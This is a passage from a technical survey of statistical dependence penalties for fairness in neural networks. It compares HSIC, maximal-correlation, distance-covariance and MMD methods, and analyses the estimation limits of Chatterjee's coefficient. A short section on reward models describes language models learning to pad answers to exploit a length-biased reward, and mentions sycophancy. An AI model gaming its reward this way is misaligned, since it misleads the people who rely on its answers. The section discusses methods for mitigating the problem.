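Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, a paper from October 2026, return to marginal independence and penalise a full layer of features. They divide the features into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it does not. The loss includes

ρ_f · HSIC(Z_fair, A) − ρ_s · HSIC(Z_sens, A)

so training removes information about A from the Fair Space and rewards its presence in the Sensitive Space. Further terms pull the Fair Space features of people with the same label together, and likewise the Sensitive Space features of people in the same group.

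A binary mask assigns each feature to one of the spaces. The algorithm computes the ratio V_A/(V_Y + V_A), where V_Y is the feature's variance within labels and V_A is its variance within groups. If a running average of this ratio exceeds 0.5, the feature goes to the Fair Space. Training therefore determines the size of the Fair Space, which does not need to be set in advance.

The table gives the largest difference between groups in how often the model predicts a given class, in percentage points, averaged over five runs. Performance is average precision, except for UTKFace, where it is the F1 score.

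| Dataset and task | Attribute | Gap, ordinary | Gap, FairSplit | Performance, ordinary | Performance, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, attractiveness | Gender | 52.8 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 80.4 |
| Adult, high income | Gender | 19.4 | 1.0 | 76.7 | 72.9 |
| UTKFace, age in three bands | Race | 27.9 | 12.6 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Gender and age | 35.2 | 16.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 |

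Each method used the settings with the lowest gap among those that kept at least 95% of ordinary performance on validation data. On CelebA, the best competing method had a gap of 20.4. HSIC on the predictions gave 23.9, and HSIC on all the features, without a split, gave 26.6. The split therefore helps somewhat, but the penalty is essential, because the gap returned to 51.7 without HSIC on the Fair Space.

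FairSplit also provides controlled evidence that enforcing marginal independence lowers predictive performance more when the label and attribute are closely related, which difFOCI's benchmarks could only suggest. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled CelebA to vary only the difference in label rates between men and women. As this difference grew from 5 to 45 points, the loss in average precision grew from 0.9 to 6.7.

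### What FairSplit's bound covers

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that the dependence between the Fair Space and A limits how far apart the groups' average outputs can be:

gap in mean outputs ≤ c · w_max · √(C · d) · √HSIC_lin(Z_fair, A)

The outputs are the scores, or logits, that the final layer computes before the softmax. C is the number of classes, d the number of features in the Fair Space and w_max the largest weight in the final layer. The constant c is at most √2 divided by the share of the smallest group.

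With two equal groups, HSIC with linear kernels is one eighth of the squared distance between the groups' mean features, so √(8 · HSIC_lin) is that distance. A linear final layer can multiply this distance by at most w_max√(C · d). In the trained models, the resulting bound was 2.0 times the actual gap on Adult, 2.4 times on CelebA, 5.5 times on UTKFace and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest group makes up 5% of the data.

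Groups with equal mean outputs can still receive different decisions. Suppose the first group's score is always 0.1, while the second's is 1.1 or −0.9 equally often. Both groups average 0.1, but a lender that accepts only positive scores accepts everyone in the first group and half of the second.

The bound also uses HSIC with a linear kernel, while the training loss uses a normalised HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on the features. If the Gaussian version is exactly zero, the linear version is zero too, but a small Gaussian value doesn't guarantee a small linear one. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have identical feature distributions. Moving 1% of one group a distance of 1,000 in the same direction shifts that group's mean by 10, but adds at most 0.000025 to the unnormalised Gaussian HSIC.

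The proof also assumes a linear final layer, which matters to anyone who reuses the features. Shkabrii and colleagues trained probes to predict A from each classifier's features. The figures are balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over groups), in per cent.

| Dataset | Linear probe, ordinary | Linear probe, FairSplit | Non-linear probe, ordinary | Non-linear probe, FairSplit | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
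| Adult | 71.7 | 60.5 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 50 |
| UTKFace | 69.4 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 60.6 | 33 |
| COMPAS | 45.1 | 25.3 | 48.5 | 35.2 | 25 |

On Adult, a non-linear probe recovers gender about as well as it does after ordinary training, even though the gap in predictions has almost vanished. On CelebA, a linear probe was 88.2% accurate on the Fair Space, compared with 85.7% on the ordinary network's features. A non-linear probe reached 94.5%.

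A Gaussian kernel should in principle penalise non-linear dependence too, but its width may explain why so much remained. For images, Shkabrii and colleagues set σ to 5 and multiply σ² by the number of features. If each feature has a standard deviation of about 1, the squared distance between two people is typically 2 per feature, and their similarity is exp(−2/50) = 0.96. When all similarities are this close to 1, the exponential is almost a straight line, and after centring the Gaussian kernel is nearly proportional to the linear one. The penalty would then act mainly on group means. Normalisation restores some weight to non-linear patterns, so the width is probably only part of the explanation. On CelebA, reducing σ to 2 raised the gap in predictions from 18.3 to 24.7 points, but the researchers did not report whether it made gender harder for a non-linear probe to recover.

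## What other dependence penalties are in use, and how do they compare?

HSIC adds up the dependence measured by many functions, weighted by the kernel. Maximal correlation uses only the most correlated pair of functions. Other penalties compare distances between people or compare the groups' distributions directly.

### Maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation can be zero when Z depends on A, but transforming the variables first may bring the dependence out. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi maximal correlation (HGR) is the highest correlation that any such transformations can reach:

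HGR(Z, A) = sup over f and g of corr(f(Z), g(A))

Maximal correlation is 0 exactly when Z ⊥ A, and 1 when some non-constant function of Z equals some function of A. In the lender's account-number code, Z has no correlation with the group, but |Z| has a correlation of 0.6, which is the maximal correlation.

For a yes-or-no attribute, maximal correlation (HGR) is the square root of T(A, Z). Any g can only relabel the two values of A, so only f needs to be optimised, and the best choice is f(Z) = P(A = 1 | Z). With two equal groups, the best accuracy at guessing the group is therefore at most 1/2 + HGR/2.

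For a continuous attribute, the two measures can differ widely. Suppose A is age, spread evenly over its range, and Z reveals only whether someone is among the oldest 1%. T(A, Z) is about 0.02, because Z explains little of the overall variation in age. HGR is 1, because Z equals a function of age. This leak would therefore add almost nothing to a penalty on T but would raise a penalty on HGR to its maximum.

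When both variables take only a few values, HGR can be calculated exactly. It is the second-largest singular value of the matrix whose entries are the joint probabilities, each divided by the square root of the product of its two marginal probabilities. For postcode and group, this matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere, so its singular values are 1 and 0.6, and HGR is 0.6.

With continuous features, searching over all functions is useless. If no two people in a mini-batch have the same Z, some function f maps each person's Z to that person's A, so the sample correlation between f(Z) and A is 1 even when Z and A are independent. Every practical estimator therefore has to limit the functions it considers, tightly enough to avoid overestimating dependence but loosely enough to detect it when it is real.

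### Neural and polynomial estimators

*Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features* (Grari, Ruf and colleagues, 2019) uses two small neural networks as f and g, and penalises the main network's predictions rather than its features. Each training step standardises the outputs of f and g over the mini-batch and adjusts both networks to raise the average product of those outputs. The main network is then updated to lower its prediction error plus λ times that average product.

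An earlier method by Mary and colleagues estimates probability densities with kernels and penalises the χ² divergence, an upper bound on HGR². The bound can be loose. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.9, HGR² is 0.81 but χ² is 4.3.

Grari and colleagues compared the two methods on US Census data, to predict child poverty, and on data about violent crime in US communities. The protected attributes were the percentage of women and the percentage of one ethnic group. They also sorted the test examples into 50 bins by attribute and measured how far each bin's average prediction was from the overall average.

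| Dataset | Penalty | Squared error | HGR, neural estimate | HGR, kernel-density estimate | Average gap across bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | None | 0.274 | 0.212 | 0.181 | 0.059 |
| Census | Neural HGR | 0.526 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Census | Kernel-density χ² | 0.541 | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| Crime | None | 0.384 | 0.732 | 0.525 | 0.353 |
| Crime | Neural HGR | 0.781 | 0.356 | 0.097 | 0.039 |
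| Crime | Kernel-density χ² | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.115 | 0.064 |

At similar errors, the neural penalty left smaller gaps across the bins. But the two estimates of HGR differ widely on the crime data. The model trained with the neural penalty scores 0.356 on one and 0.097 on the other. If the first value were correct, someone using a prediction to guess whether a community's attribute is above the median could be right up to 68% of the time, or up to 55% if the second were correct.

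The kernel-density and neural estimates may both be wrong. Giuliani and Lombardi (2025), in *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression*, tested the estimators on simulated data where the true dependence was known. The kernel-density method often underestimated it. The neural method overestimated it on points scattered around a circle, and the functions it had learned did not generalise to new points from the same distribution.

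Their own estimator restricts f and g to polynomials, usually of degree 5. Unlike the neural method, it gives the same result on every run. Raising the degree can never lower the estimate, but on three real datasets, going beyond degree 3 added little. A faster version leaves one variable untransformed and fits a polynomial of the other to it by least squares, then swaps the roles and keeps the higher correlation.

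Each restriction misses some kinds of dependence. If A and Z lie on a unit circle, A² = 1 − Z², so two polynomials of degree 2 give a correlation of 1. The faster version gives a correlation of 0, because the average of A is zero at every Z and vice versa. The two-polynomial version underestimates dependence in patterns that alternate quickly. If two groups occupy six alternating stripes of equal width along one feature, the true HGR is 1, but the best polynomial of degree 5 reaches only 0.48.

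Giuliani and Lombardi then trained networks with each penalty, applying it only when the estimated correlation between prediction and attribute exceeded a set limit. The table gives training times and validation scores, which are R² for the first two datasets and area under the ROC curve (AUC) for Adult. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset, attribute and limit | No penalty | Two polynomials | One polynomial | Neural |
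|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income, 0.4 | 0.69 (32 s) | 0.20 (70 s) | 0.22 (38 s) | 0.19 (88 s) |
| Communities, percentage white, 0.3 | 0.52 (6 s) | 0.27 (39 s) | 0.27 (12 s) | 0.28 (60 s) |
| Adult, age, 0.2 | 0.91 (15 s) | 0.88 (57 s) | 0.87 (22 s) | 0.88 (73 s) |

The scores are almost the same for all three penalties, so speed is the clearest difference. Each method measured the correlation with its own estimator, so equal limits do not guarantee equal fairness. On the communities data, all three met the limit of 0.3 in training, but on validation data the correlation was 0.37 and 0.36 for the polynomial methods and 0.46 for the neural one.

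### Soft-HGR and its conditional form

One pair of functions may not capture all the dependence. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2020), in *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning*, define HGR for k pairs, where each new pair must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. That constraint is hard to enforce during training, so they use a relaxed version called Soft-HGR:

max over f and g of E[f(Z)ᵀg(A)] − ½ tr(cov(f(Z)) cov(g(A)))

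Here f and g each return k numbers with mean zero. The second term stops the networks from raising the score by scaling up their outputs. With one pair whose correlation is ρ, the maximum is ρ²/2, so the postcode scores 0.18 instead of 0.6. With several pairs, the maximum is half the sum of their squared correlations.

For weak dependence, this sum approximates mutual information, which suggests a penalty for dependence given the label:

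Soft-HGR(Z, (A, Y)) − Soft-HGR(Z, Y)

The difference is what the features reveal about the attribute and label together, minus what they reveal about the label alone. With enough pairs, it is zero exactly when Z ⊥ A | Y, but with a single pair it can be zero even when the features fully reveal the attribute. Suppose group and repayment are independent coin flips and the features contain exact copies of both. The best single pair has a correlation of 1 in each term, because it can use repayment in both, so the difference is zero. With two pairs, the difference rises to 0.5.

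Lee and colleagues tested this penalty, Soft-HGR, with a single pair on a hidden layer of 50 features, using the communities data. It had no advantage over the kernel-density method when they measured dependence with HGR, and a modest one when they measured it with mutual information. It was about five times faster. In another test, they took a network trained without a penalty and trained it for five more steps on only ten examples with known attributes. Soft-HGR then achieved a better trade-off than the kernel-density method on both measures. This result matters where privacy law or cost makes attribute data scarce.

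### Distance covariance

Distance covariance asks whether people who are far apart in their features also tend to be far apart in their attributes. One tabulates the distances between every two people, once for Z and once for A, and subtracts row and column averages as in HSIC. The estimate is the average product of corresponding entries:

dCov²_n = (1/n²) Σ_ij D^Z_ij D^A_ij

The population value is zero exactly when the variables are independent, provided average distances are finite. In effect, distances replace HSIC's kernel similarities, so there is no kernel width to choose. For the account-number code, the value is 0.045. Dividing the features by ten also divides this value by ten, so a network can still lower the penalty by shrinking its features, though more slowly than with a Gaussian HSIC of fixed width.

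Distance covariance also gives more weight to extreme values than Gaussian HSIC does. In the earlier example, where 1% of one group moves a distance of 1,000, Gaussian HSIC rises by at most 0.000025, while distance covariance rises by about 0.025.

Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, penalise distance covariance for demographic parity and a conditional version for equalized odds. For each person in the mini-batch, the conditional version computes a distance covariance in which people with similar labels count more. A Gaussian kernel on the label sets these weights. The population value is

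E[12 f(Y)⁴ · dCov²(Z, A | Y)]

where f is the density of the label. The factor f(Y)⁴ simplifies the computation, but it nearly removes rare labels from the penalty. If 10% of applicants default and the kernel is narrow, a given amount of dependence among defaulters counts about 59,000 times less than the same dependence among those who repay. One factor of nine comes from the number of people and four more from the density.

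The kernel's width is also a problem in small batches. Huang and Liu's rule sets it to 0.46 for a batch of 64 with a single label coded 0 or 1. Someone with the opposite label then counts about a tenth as much as someone with the same label, so the penalty partly discourages features from predicting the label. Huang and Liu prove that the estimates converge, and suggest that the result indicates the batch size needed. But their bound contains unspecified constants, and even if these were 1, it would give no useful guarantee for a batch of 64.

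They compared their penalties on predictions with the kernel-density HGR method and FERMI, which penalises a form of mutual information. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps between groups in percentage points. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in true-positive and true-negative rates.

| Penalty | CelebA accuracy | CelebA acceptance gap | CelebA error-rate gap | UTKFace accuracy | UTKFace acceptance gap | UTKFace error-rate gap |
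|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 39.7 | 20.5 | 82.2 | 25.7 | 14.7 |
| Kernel-density HGR | 80.4 | 24.7 | 1.2 | 80.5 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| FERMI | 80.6 | 24.8 | 0.5 | 80.1 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Distance covariance | 80.6 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 78.1 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Conditional distance covariance | 80.3 | 24.4 | 0.3 | 79.8 | 11.8 | 1.2 |

The CelebA task is to predict attractiveness, with gender as the protected attribute, and the UTKFace task is to predict age, with race as the attribute. On CelebA, distance covariance left an acceptance gap of 24 points, which is far from the independence it targets. It came much closer to equalized odds, even though the penalty isn't designed for that criterion. Its clearest advantage over FERMI is speed. Training on CelebA took 45 minutes without a penalty, 46 with distance covariance, 55 with the conditional version and more than six hours with FERMI.

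### Maximum mean discrepancy and the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty

If A divides people into two groups, one can compare the groups' distributions directly. Let S₁₁ and S₀₀ be the average kernel similarity between two members of the same group, and S₁₀ the average similarity between members of different groups. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = S₁₁ + S₀₀ − 2S₁₀

With equal groups and the same kernel, HSIC is one eighth of this, so the two penalties differ only in scale. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* combines the same three averages in another way:

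D_CS = log S₁₁ + log S₀₀ − 2 log S₁₀

The Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is based on the inequality of the same name. It depends on the angle between two distributions treated as vectors, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on the distance between them. Given a suitable kernel, both are zero exactly when the distributions match.

The paper gives two reasons to prefer the angle, neither conclusive. It proves that for normal distributions D_CS never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distributions differ, and calls this a tighter bound. But a smaller number is a better bound only if it still limits the fairness gap, which this inequality does not establish. The paper also describes the penalty as robust to scale. The logarithms cancel any constant factor in the similarities, but not the scale of Z. If group and postcode matched perfectly and the kernel width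 were 1, dividing the account-number code's features by ten would reduce its D_CS from 0.43 to 0.00005. The paper protects against this by setting the width from the median distance.

The experiments are more favourable. The table for the Adult income data uses gender as the protected attribute and gives figures in percentages or percentage points. The true-positive gap compares men and women who really have high incomes.

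| Penalty | Accuracy | Acceptance gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap in average predictions | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| MMD on features | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC on predictions | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty had the smallest true-positive gap here and in the five other tabular comparisons, which used race or gender on Adult, COMPAS and a newer census dataset. Mutual information had the smallest acceptance gap in four of the six comparisons. The small true-positive gap on Adult is not enough for equalized odds, which also requires equal false-positive rates. Men in this dataset are more likely to have high incomes, so if acceptance and true-positive rates are both nearly equal, the model must wrongly classify a larger share of low-income women than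 of low-income men as high earners.

### Continuous attributes

MMD compares groups, but a mini-batch rarely contains two people of exactly the same age, and dividing age into bins has the same drawbacks as binning a continuous label. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025) avoids bins with a measure based on integral probability metrics. Such a metric takes a set of functions and finds the one whose average differs most between two distributions. MMD is the case where the set contains every function, up to a certain size, that the kernel can represent.

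For each person i, Kong and colleagues compare the features of people of similar age with the features of everyone else in the sample. A kernel on age gives person j a weight w_ij, and these weights sum to 1. The estimate averages the resulting discrepancies:

(1/n) Σ_i [Σ_{j,k≠i} c_ij c_ik κ(Z_j, Z_k)]^½, with c_ij = w_ij − 1/(n − 1)

Here κ is the kernel on the features. The population value bounds how much the average output of any later model in the chosen set of functions can vary with age. For a model outside the set, the bound is looser by twice the error in approximating that model with a function from the set. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that kernel functions are usually very smooth, so the guarantee may not cover a model with sharp thresholds.

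The estimator smooths over age but not over the features, so its rate of convergence does not depend on the number of features, which is an advantage over nearest-neighbour estimates of T. However, in a small batch its value does not approach zero even when Z and A are independent. For example, the estimate is roughly 0.2 in a batch of 64 people if about ten effectively count as similar in age and the average feature similarity is 0.5.

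Kong and colleagues tested the penalty on 50 features, with age as the attribute on Adult and the percentage of Black residents on the communities data. It gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than penalties on the predictions, an adversarial method, and methods that split the attribute at its median. MMD with more bins still did worse, and stopped improving after ten bins on Adult and three on the communities data. The penalties on predictions had lower training loss but did worse on test data, which Kong and colleagues attribute to overfitting. On two social-network datasets, where they found no overfitting, penalising the features made predictions no fairer at a given accuracy, but the features revealed less about the attribute. A version for equal opportunity uses only people with a positive label. The method handles only one continuous attribute at a time.

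### When equal averages are enough

All these penalties aim at full independence, but some decision-makers only want average predictions to be equal. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* argues that full independence is then the wrong target, because it also constrains the spread and shape of the predictions. The paper instead penalises

DPVar = Var(E[Ŷ | A])

From a simulation in the paper, we can calculate how much each constraint increases prediction error. The label depends on two inputs. The average of X₁ changes with A, while X₂ averages zero at every value of A but varies more at some values than at others. The best linear predictor has a squared error of 0.03. Requiring its predictions to have the same average at every value of A forces it to drop X₁, which raises the error to 1.01. Requiring full independence from A forces it to drop X₂ as well,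 which raises the error to 6.01, no better than predicting the mean. A nonlinear predictor could keep the sign of X₂, which is independent of A, but using that sign alone still gives an error of about 3.4.

Penalising DPVar requires the average prediction at each value of A, and these averages change as the network trains. The paper fits a second network to predict Ŷ from A and updates it throughout training. One solver uses a formula for how this regression affects the gradient, and the other differentiates through several of the regression's training steps.

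In a benchmark of 21 datasets with 11 random seeds each, the second solver most often had the lowest error within a given limit on DPVar. On the communities data, with ten demographic attributes at once, HSIC did about as well as both solvers over most of the range. That HSIC baseline uses linear kernels, so it does not enforce full independence either. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the paper's argument than the benchmark.

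Equal averages offer little protection to a lender that shares its features or scores, since the account-number code satisfies them too.

### Reward models for language models

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. People often choose the longer answer, so the reward model can learn to reward length itself, which is the spurious attribute A in this case. The language model then learns to pad its answers.

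In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues train two scoring heads on the same features, one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. They discard the length-correlated head before training the language model. The method almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But the penalty uses ordinary correlation, so it could miss a score that favoured very short and very long answers equally.

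*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses an MMD penalty instead, which can detect such patterns. It also addresses sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. A marginal penalty is risky here too. Some long answers are better because they are more complete, and removing all dependence on length would also remove that difference.

### Choosing between the penalties

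No published experiment compares all these penalties on the same features with the same tuning. Most of the experiments above penalise a single prediction, and only Lee and colleagues, Kong and colleagues, and the MMD baseline in the Adult comparison penalise a layer of features. The table therefore compares what each method requires. B is the number of examples in a mini-batch, and the amounts of computation assume straightforward implementations. Every method also needs a penalty weight or a limit.

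| Penalty | Conditional form | Attributes | Main settings | Cost per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| difFOCI | Yes, given any variable | Yes-or-no or ordered | Inverse temperature β | B² |
| HSIC | Separately for each label value | Any type with a kernel | Kernel widths | B² |
| CIRCE | Yes, including continuous labels | Any type with a kernel | Kernel widths, ridge parameter | B², plus terms that grow with the held-out sample |
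| Neural HGR | None, but can penalise prediction errors instead | Any type a network can take as input | Two networks and their training steps | B per training step |
| Soft-HGR | Difference of two terms | Any type a network can take as input | Networks, number of function pairs | B per training step |
| Polynomial HGR | None | One numerical attribute | Polynomial degrees | B per solver step |
| Distance covariance | Yes, with a kernel on the label | Numerical, including vectors | None, or label-kernel width | B², or B³ if conditional |
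| MMD and Cauchy–Schwarz | Separately for each label value | Groups | Kernel width | B² |
| Averaged MMD for continuous attributes | Among people with a positive label | One continuous attribute | Kernel widths for features and attribute | B³ |
| DPVar | None | Numerical, including vectors | Regression network and its training steps | B per training step |

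## When does a low estimate hide real dependence?

An estimate of dependence can be too low because of noise or bias. Noise lowers the estimate when the people in a mini-batch happen to show less dependence than the population does. Bias here means that the estimator gives too low a value on average across mini-batches. Noise mostly cancels out over thousands of training steps, but bias affects every step in the same way.

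### Noise in a single mini-batch

When a numerical attribute is independent of a single feature, ξ_n averages zero and has a variance of about 2/(5n). The nearest-neighbour estimate T_n is noisier. Shi and colleagues' formula for its variance under independence gives 16/(15n) for one feature.

| People in the sample | Standard deviation of ξ_n | Standard deviation of T_n, one feature |
|---|---|---|
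| 8 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

These are large-sample formulas, so the first row is only a rough guide. For a yes-or-no attribute with two equal groups, ξ_n is noisier than in the table, with a standard deviation of about 0.17 in a batch of 32.

A classifier can guess the group with 60% accuracy even when T is only 0.04. In a batch of 32, the estimate ξ_n has a standard deviation nearly three times 0.04, so more than a third of such batches would give a negative value even if T were 0.04.

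Conditioning on a numerical label makes the estimate noisier. If A is independent of both Z and Y, Shi and colleagues' formula gives the variance of T_n(A, Z | Y) as the sum of the variances of two unconditional estimates, one for the label alone and one for the label and features together. With one feature and 32 people, the standard deviation is about 0.26.

Averaging over batches reduces all of these figures. Across 31 batches of 32 people, about 1,000 in total, the average ξ_n has a standard deviation of 0.02, the same as a single estimate from 1,000 people. Training doesn't compute this average, but small gradient steps have much the same effect. In the long run, the network minimises its task loss plus λ times the average batch estimate.

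That average can still be wrong. Averaging over 31 separate batches of 32 reduces the noise to about that of a sample of 1,000, but the bias is still that of a sample of 32, because each person's nearest neighbour has to come from the same small batch.

### How much dependence can ξ and T detect?

Statisticians have mostly studied these coefficients as tests. A test at the 5% level declares dependence when the estimate exceeds a threshold that it would exceed only 5% of the time under independence. The test's power is the probability that it detects real dependence.

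Auddy, Deb and Nandy (2021), in *Exact Detection Thresholds for Chatterjee's Correlation*, derive a formula for the power of the test based on ξ_n when the dependence is weak and the sample large:

power ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − √n · ξ/√0.4)

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ξ = 0.04, power is about 10% with 32 people and 64% with 1,000. Reaching 80% takes about 1,550 people. For two normally distributed variables with a small correlation ρ, ξ is about 0.55ρ², so ξ = 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of 0.27. An ordinary correlation test would need only about 85 people to detect that correlation with 80% power, although it would miss many nonlinear patterns.

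Because ξ depends on the square of the correlation, power falls quickly as dependence weakens. With the n^(−1/4) detection limit mentioned earlier, detecting a correlation half as large takes 16 times as many people. Tests that reach the usual n^(−1/2) rate need only four times as many. A leak that affects few people is also hard to detect. If A is a function of Z for 10% of people and is unrelated to Z for the rest, T is 0.01, and a test needs about 25,000 people to reach 80% power.

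Older rank tests detect weak dependence better than ξ_n does. Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, compare ξ_n with three of them, including Hoeffding's D (1948). When dependence weakens in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows, the power of the ξ_n test falls to 5%, its false-alarm rate, while the older tests keep substantial power. In one simulation with normal variables, the correlation was about 0.18 for 500 observations and 0.04 for 10,000. The ξ_n test detected it in 10% and 4.5% of runs, compared with about 95% for the older tests at both sizes. With 500 observations, ξ_n detected W-shaped and sinusoidal patterns slightly more often than the older tests, but not in larger samples, where the patterns were weaker. Speed is no reason to prefer ξ_n either, since Hoeffding's D took almost the same time to compute.

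The conditional coefficient has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues studied it in a favourable setting, where the tester knows the distribution of A given Y and can simulate fresh attributes for comparison. The test based on T_n still had no power against dependence of order 1/√n that an optimal test could detect.

Bickel (2022), in *Measures of independence and functional dependence*, attributes the problem to the fact that ξ_n compares only neighbours. A weak trend hardly changes the attribute from one person in the line to the next, so it is visible only in comparisons between people who are far apart. Bickel proves that the test generally has no power against nearby alternatives. The exceptions are alternatives equivalent to models in which the variables are independent and only their separate distributions change, so a significant result would be misleading.

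Much of the problem comes from the estimator, since other estimators of the same quantity detect dependence more often. Azadkia and Dette simulated 10,000 pairs with a correlation of 0.1. The test based on ξ_n detected the dependence in 21% of runs, and their kernel version detected it in 69% to 75%, depending on the kernel. They also tested Lin and Han's modification, which uses several neighbours per person. At a correlation of about 0.07 and the same sample size, it detected the dependence in 42% of runs with 9 neighbours and in 98% with 100, although the two versions also set their thresholds differently.

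### Does low power matter for a penalty?

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues mention Bickel's criticism but say in a footnote that it does not affect them, because they do not use the coefficient to test independence. For training, this is largely right. A test must decide from one sample, whereas a penalty only needs gradients that point the right way on average. A batch of 32 is far too small to tell whether T is 0 or 0.04, but training on thousands of such batches can still push T down. The softmax in difFOCI also spreads weight over several neighbours, much like the modifications that raise power, though none of these power results directly covers difFOCI's surrogate.

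The reply is less convincing when somebody treats a low value as evidence that the features are clean, because they are then using the estimate as a test. If the lender computes ξ_n on 1,000 held-out applicants and gets 0.01, a true value of 0.04 is only one and a half standard deviations away. The reply also leaves out bias, which is the more serious problem for training.

### Patterns too fine for the batch

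Suppose two equal groups again alternate in narrow stripes along a single feature, so that T = 1. If a batch has c people per stripe on average, ξ_n averages about

1 − tanh(c/2)/(c/2)

This is 0.98 for c = 100, 0.80 for c = 10, 0.08 for c = 1 and 0.0008 for c = 0.1. With 640 stripes and batches of 64, c is 0.1, so the next person in line is typically several stripes away and about equally likely to belong to either group. Averaging the estimates from a million such batches would still give 0.0008, while a single sample of 64,000 people would give 0.98.

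Bücher and Dette (2024), in *On the lack of weak continuity of Chatterjee's correlation coefficient*, prove that for numerical attributes, at any fixed sample size, some dependence with ξ = 1 is almost impossible to detect. They start with points on the diagonal of a square, where A = Z, then cut the square into vertical strips and shuffle them. A is still a function of Z, so ξ = 1, but with enough strips the points cover the square almost evenly, as they would under independence. The result holds for any test whose statistic changes continuously with the data, so switching from ranks to kernels does not avoid it.

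Their result also limits confidence intervals for ξ. If a method's 95% intervals are valid for every distribution with continuous variables, and their endpoints vary continuously with the data, then the interval must extend up to 1 in at least 90% of samples. A low estimate therefore cannot rule out strong dependence without an assumption about the data, such as that the probability of belonging to a group changes smoothly with the features. Intervals that become accurate only as the sample grows, for one fixed distribution at a time, may still exist.

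A later model may learn very fine patterns that the penalty misses. Such patterns are hard for the model to learn too, but it may have 100,000 records to learn from, while the penalty is computed from 64 at a time.

### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

Even when A depends smoothly on Z, T_n is usually too low if Z has many features, because nearest neighbours are then some distance apart and their attributes agree less often than they should. Azadkia, Chen and Han (2026), in *Bias correction for Chatterjee's graph-based correlation coefficient*, show that for d features this bias shrinks like n^(−2/d), apart from a smaller term of order 1/n. They assume that the distribution of A changes smoothly with the features and that the features lie in a bounded region without thinly populated areas. They also show that this rate cannot be improved in general.

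| Number of features d | n^(−2/d) for n = 32 | n^(−2/d) for n = 1,000 | Increase in n needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 2 times |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 32 times |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 34 million times |

The actual bias is this number times a constant that depends on the distribution, so the table shows only how slowly the bias falls. With four or more features, the bias no longer falls faster than the noise and needs to be corrected.

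Azadkia and colleagues estimate the bias and subtract it. They first fit a regression that uses the features to predict the probability that A ≥ t for every threshold t. They then use the fitted probabilities to calculate how much agreement T_n loses by using a neighbour with slightly different features. In their simulations, a numerical attribute depended on only one of d features, with an underlying correlation of 0.9 and a true T of 0.58. The table gives the root-mean-square error with 900 people, and how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

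| Number of features | Error, original | Error, corrected | Coverage, original | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 82% | 97% |
| 6 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 28% | 96% |
| 8 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.035 | 0% | 94% |

With ten features, the uncorrected interval never contained the true value in 1,000 runs. When the dependence was weak (an underlying correlation of 0.3, where T is 0.05), the error with ten features was 0.041 with or without the correction. The error was also about 0.041 under full independence, so nearly all of it was noise. Bias therefore does the most harm while the features still contain a lot of information about the protected attribute.

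If this correction were used in a penalty, it too would need refitting as the features change. The version in the simulations uses polynomials of degree 2, which with 512 features have 131,841 terms, far too many to fit on a batch of 32 examples.

The number of features can overstate the problem. A network may compute 512 features that vary in only a few independent ways, so the points lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the 512-dimensional space. *Azadkia-Chatterjee's correlation coefficient adapts to manifold data* (2022) shows that the coefficient's large-sample variance under independence then depends only on the dimension of the manifold. The bias should also be smaller, because neighbours on a four-dimensional surface are about as close as in a four-dimensional space. For a batch of 32, n^(−2/d) would be 0.18 with d = 4 instead of 0.99 with d = 512. But if the network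 adds even modest noise in hundreds of other directions, the points leave the surface and the advantage disappears.

### The impossibility theorem for conditional tests

A continuous label, unlike one with only a few values, also imposes a theoretical limit on testing for conditional dependence. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that if a test of Z ⊥ A | Y raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution, it also detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than declaring dependence at random in 5% of cases.

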